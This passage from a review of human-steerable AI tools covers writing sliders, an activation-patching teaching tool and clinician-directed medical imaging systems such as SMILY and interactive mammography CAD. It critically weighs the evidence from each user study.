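Sliders can also help when people do not know what to ask for. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) presents a writing tool that samples several drafts from a language model and finds the main directions in which the model's activations vary across the drafts. Another model gives each direction a name, such as "warmth", and the writer adjusts it with a slider.

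Sixteen people used this tool and a version with only written prompts. They reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with the sliders, and rated their success about the same with both, although each slider adjustment took about 15 seconds to produce new text. Fifteen said they would not have thought to request the same changes in a prompt. Self-reports are stronger evidence here than in a classification task, because the writer is the best judge of whether the tone is right.

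### Letting beginners run experiments

PatchLens, the tool that Lincroft and colleagues built after their workshop, lets people without a technical background try activation patching. The user enters two similar prompts for the model to complete, for example one about which city the Eiffel Tower is in and one about the Colosseum. They then drag an internal state from the first prompt onto the second, at the same layer of the network. If the second answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the copied state was enough to cause the change.

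Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a popular tool that shows how the parts of a small language model work. Both tools are interactive, but only PatchLens lets users change the model's internal states. The researchers randomly assigned people with no formal background in AI to one of the tools, and the results cover 61 participants.

| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
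|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 57% | 67% |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand, out of 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |

The PatchLens group answered 1.22 fewer of the 13 questions correctly on average than the Transformer Explainer group, with a 95% interval from 2.78 fewer to 0.34 more. The result doesn't settle which tool teaches better, but it makes a substantial advantage for PatchLens unlikely. Some of the gap may not reflect learning. About a quarter of it comes from one question that used a term only Transformer Explainer taught, and the people assigned to that tool were more interested in AI to begin with. Participants took no test beforehand, so the study cannot show how much anyone learned.

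PatchLens users explored far more than Transformer Explainer users, partly because PatchLens displays nothing until the user runs a prompt. Transformer Explainer opens with an example, and nine of its 29 users never ran a prompt. Many PatchLens users adapted questions from the tutorial, for example by replacing a favourite colour with a favourite pet. Whether people use the control they have may therefore depend on whether the tool has shown them what to try.

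Interpreting the result is harder. If a patch leaves the answer unchanged, a beginner cannot easily tell whether the copied state was irrelevant, the prompts were unsuitable or the tool had failed. One participant spent a long time dragging states between prompts and still did not think it had worked. Users of the bird classifier also had trouble interpreting an unchanged answer, which they took as a sign that the label was right.

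In Lincroft and colleagues' data, people who rated their understanding higher also tended to answer more questions correctly within each group, with correlations of 0.44 for PatchLens and 0.52 for Transformer Explainer. But the PatchLens group rated its understanding slightly higher on average than the Transformer Explainer group, even though it scored ten percentage points lower on the test. Comparing the two tools only by users' self-ratings would therefore have missed the gap in test scores.

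## Studies with clinicians who direct the model

A person can steer a model well only if they know which region matters, and the students who steered the bird classifier were not bird experts. Pathologists and radiologists often know their images better than the people who build the models. A few research teams have let these clinicians direct a model, or choose what it shows them, while they make a diagnosis.

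### Three ways to refine a search

A pathologist who is unsure about a tissue sample may look for similar images from earlier patients whose diagnoses are known. At Google, Cai, Reif and colleagues built SMILY, a search tool for this purpose, which they describe in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (2019). A neural network turns each image into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that works like a position in space, so that similar images lie close together. SMILY shows the images nearest to the patient's, with their diagnoses.

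The network's idea of similarity may not suit the case. It may match the amount of connective tissue when the pathologist cares about the shape of one gland. SMILY offers three ways to correct this, none of which changes the network:

- Region: the user crops part of the image. The crop becomes the new query, and SMILY compares it with crops of a similar size.
- Example: the user marks useful results. SMILY averages their embeddings and searches around that average, ignoring the patient's image.
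- Concept: the user moves a slider, for example for "fused glands", to get results with more or less of that feature.

To make the sliders, two pathologists labelled the concepts in 100 images. For each concept, a linear classifier then found the direction v in which embeddings with the concept differ from embeddings without it. Setting the slider to s moves the query q to

q′ = q + s v

and SMILY finds the images nearest to the new position. Twenty labelled images were enough to find nearly the same direction as all of them.

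Cai and colleagues first checked that the tools worked by having pathologists rate, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the desired feature appeared in the search results. The pathologists did not know which results came from a refined search.

| Tool | Original search | Refined search | Cases with more of the feature after refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 2.8 | 5.3 | 88% |
| Example | 2.8 | 4.6 | 82% |
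| Concept | 2.6 | 5.4 | 99% |

The sliders were the most reliable tool, but they could still return misleading results. One slider was for fused glands, which help to distinguish two grades of prostate cancer. At its maximum, it also returned some harmless tissue with small dots that look similar.

### Twelve pathologists and six prostate images

Twelve pathologists then each assessed six prostate images that other pathologists had disagreed about. They used SMILY for three and a conventional list of similar images for the other three, and rated both on seven-point scales.

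| Rating | Conventional list | SMILY |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images found | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Effort | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Trust in the system's capability | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Trust in its benevolence | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Would use it in practice | 2.7 | 5.6 |

All these differences were statistically significant, and all 12 pathologists preferred SMILY. Control reduced their effort, probably because they would otherwise have had to page through results to find a relevant one. But SMILY also let users filter the results by diagnosis and see them on a plot, so the three refinement tools may not account for all of the improvement.

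The interface had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy (p = 0.55) or on confidence. Cai and colleagues describe this as no loss in accuracy, but the study had only 36 diagnoses per interface. If about half of them were right, the 95% interval for the difference would extend roughly 23 percentage points in each direction. The study could therefore have missed a large gain or loss.

The interviews showed that pathologists also used the tools to investigate unexpected results, which Cai and colleagues had not designed them for. When the search returned unexpected images, pathologists wondered whether the algorithm was wrong or they had missed something. One kept seeing images of a possible precursor of cancer and said, "Now I'm questioning myself". To find out, pathologists cropped out the feature they thought was misleading the search and searched again. If the odd results disappear,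 the feature probably caused them, and the pathologist can judge whether it matters medically.

### Marks shown unasked and marks shown on a click

Computer-aided detection programs traditionally mark suspicious spots on a mammogram so that the radiologist can check for any they overlooked. But *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver, 2012) found that radiologists ignored more than two-thirds of these marks. Radiologists also miss many cancers that they see but judge harmless, and a mark alone does little to correct that judgement.

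*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes an alternative in which the program's marks stay hidden until a radiologist clicks on a marked spot, which then shows its outline and a malignancy score. This is a weaker form of control than steering because the program analyses the whole mammogram before the reading starts, and a click changes only which evidence the radiologist sees.

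Four screening radiologists and five other trained readers tested the system on 120 cases, including 40 cancers that the original screening had missed. The table shows the percentage of cancers they located, averaged over false-alarm rates of up to 10%. For the last column, a formula combined the reader's score for each reported spot with the program's score, without any clicking.

| Readers | No help | Clicking | Scores combined by formula |
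|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24.9 | 29.3 | 32.7 |
| Other readers | 25.2 | 39.2 | 33.0 |
| All | 25.1 | 34.8 | 32.9 |

Clicking improved the overall result significantly, but the formula did about as well, and slightly better for the four radiologists. The benefit may therefore come mostly from a second opinion on the same spot rather than from control. Clicking added almost no time. *Effectiveness of an Interactive CAD System for Mammographic Mass Detection* (Karssemeijer, Samulski and colleagues, 2008) reports an earlier test in which readers clicked on an average of 13.6 locations per case and were no slower than without the program.

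In a study published in 2013, Hupse and colleagues compared clicking with prompts. Nine radiologists and three residents read 200 cases, 80 of them with cancer, once with each system. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, the readers found 84% of the cancers with prompts and 91% with clicking. On a measure that also accounts for false alarms, performance rose from 0.57 without help to 0.62 with clicking, while prompts made no difference.

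However, the clicked marks came with a suspicion score and the prompts did not. The researchers, quoted in Health Imaging's *Asking for help*, recommend using the two features together. Comparing clicked marks with prompts that also carried scores would show whether the click itself matters.

### Commercial mammography programs

Transpara, a program from ScreenPoint Medical, has offered both kinds of help. Rodríguez-Ruiz and other researchers tested version 1.3 in 2019 with 14 radiologists and 240 mammograms. The program could mark suspicious spots, and it gave a score from 1 to 100 when a radiologist clicked on a region where it had detected something. It always displayed a score from 1 to 10 for the whole examination, which clicking did not change.

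With this help, the radiologists' average AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.89, and they found 86% of the cancers instead of 83%, in about the same time. The program alone also reached 0.89. Because radiologists had the marks, the clicks and the overall score at once, the study cannot show how much the clicks contributed.

van Winkel, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, tested version 1.6 on tomosynthesis, which produces a stack of X-ray slices through the breast. This version displayed marks and scores unasked. Half of the 18 radiologists could also click on a mark in a flat summary image to jump to the right slice. Their AUC rose by 0.041 and their reading time fell by 19%, compared with 0.020 and 4% for the others. The two halves were different people, and only one half had the summary image, so these figures are weak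 evidence for the click. Here, too, it only helped radiologists find their way around.

Later descriptions emphasize information that the program shows without the radiologist requesting it. In *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, ten radiologists could see the findings of Transpara 1.7 as they screened women between March 2021 and March 2022. *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* reports that MammoScreen 1.2, from the French company Therapixel, automatically gives the position of each suspicious spot and a score from 1 to 10. None of these functions lets a radiologist change how the program weighs the image.

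### A chest X-ray model that takes an area as input

The model in *I-AI* (Pham, Brecheisen and colleagues, 2023) changes its calculation when the user chooses an area. The user supplies a chest X-ray and asks for a diagnosis of the left lung, the right lung or the heart. The model, trained on eye-tracking recordings, predicts a heatmap of where a radiologist would look when examining that area. It then multiplies the X-ray by the heatmap, pixel by pixel, and classifies the result. The output for the heart is only whether it is enlarged, and for a lung, whether it has any abnormality.

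I-AI was right on 76.9% of the test images, compared with 71.6% for an ordinary network. This gain may have little to do with choosing an area. I-AI trained on all 1,817 images and started from a model already trained on 15 million medical pictures and captions, while the ordinary network trained on each area separately, with about 600 images per area.

Masking may not keep out all irrelevant information, because the part of the model that draws the heatmap receives the whole X-ray, and the heatmap's shape could carry information from outside the chosen area. Pham and colleagues' claim that masking prevents the model from using such information is therefore too strong. When they used heatmaps from radiologists' real gazes, accuracy rose to 81.3%, although these maps covered only 18% of the image, down from 43%. They take this as evidence that looking in the right place helps, but radiologists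 may look longer at something abnormal, so a real gaze map could partly reveal the answer. The study did not test whether clinicians make better diagnoses with the model.

### When the heatmap is in the wrong place

Clinicians who know where the evidence should be can also notice when a model's heatmap misses it. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how they respond. Eight radiologists assessed 300 cases alone and then again, more than two weeks later, with a model that gave a probability of cancer, suggested risk grades and showed a heatmap. Their sensitivity rose from 67.9% to 74.0%, while their specificity barely changed. The assisted reading always came second, so some of the gain could come from practice.

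Zhong and colleagues describe four disputed cases in which most readers kept a diagnosis that contradicted the model's:

| Model's diagnosis | Readers who thought the heatmap was misplaced | Readers who kept a contradictory diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, correctly | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Malignant, wrongly | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Benign, wrongly | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Benign, correctly | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

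In the first two cases, most readers disregarded the model when its heatmap fell on the wrong region. As a result, six of them avoided a false alarm in one case, but seven missed a cancer in the other. Readers were almost as likely to disregard the model in the last two cases, where they all thought the heatmap was well placed, so the heatmap's position may not have been their reason.

According to the captions for four other cases, however, all eight readers thought the heatmap was misplaced, yet three or four per case switched to the model's diagnosis, which was right each time. This is hard to reconcile with the main text, where Zhong and colleagues write that readers changed their grades only when the heatmap covered a relevant area, so the captions may contain an error.

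Across the whole study, readers made few grade changes when the heatmap covered less than half of the lesion. But more than 70% of cases had a better heatmap, so fewer changes would be expected in the rest anyway. To show that readers treat a misplaced heatmap as a warning, the study would need to report the rate of grade changes for each kind of heatmap. The readers also could not move the model's attention to the lesion to see whether its diagnosis changed.

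### Confirming a suspicion and missing something else

When a clinician directs a model to a suspected spot, its output may reflect the clinician's own suspicion. Some pathologists using SMILY felt reassured when refining a search returned more images with the diagnosis they had in mind. This reassurance can be circular, because if a pathologist marks several grade 4 cancers as examples, SMILY searches for images similar to those and no longer uses the patient's image. More grade 4 results then show that grade 4 cancers resemble one another, but they aren't evidence about the patient. Cai and colleagues name confirmation bias as a risk but did not measure it.

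The ultrasound model has a similar weakness, because it uses the radiologist's description of the lesion as input. In one case of cancer, removing the word "indistinct", which describes a blurred margin, lowered the predicted probability of cancer by 0.744. A radiologist who already suspects cancer may be quicker to call a margin indistinct, and could then mistake the model's high probability for independent support. Zhong and colleagues found that using different readers' descriptions mostly made no significant difference to the model's accuracy, but they did not test whether the model's answers moved towards each reader's first diagnosis.

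Click-to-query systems avoid this problem because the program calculates its scores before anyone clicks. But a radiologist can still give too much weight to a mark that appears where they expected one. In the study with 120 mammograms, about nine in ten of the marks that readers revealed were false, so the score mattered more than the presence of a mark.

The same study comes closest to measuring what clinicians can miss when they choose which regions to check. The program had correctly marked 41 cancer regions. On average, readers neither clicked on nor reported five of them, and the four radiologists averaged 6.5. Ordinary prompts would have shown these regions, although radiologists might have ignored the prompts. Clicking did not necessarily cause these oversights, because readers may have missed the same regions without the program.

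None of these studies measured how often directing a model strengthens a wrong suspicion. To do that, researchers would need to record each clinician's diagnosis before they use the controls, count how often those who were wrong keep their diagnosis, and compare that rate with the rate among clinicians who see a static explanation from the same model.
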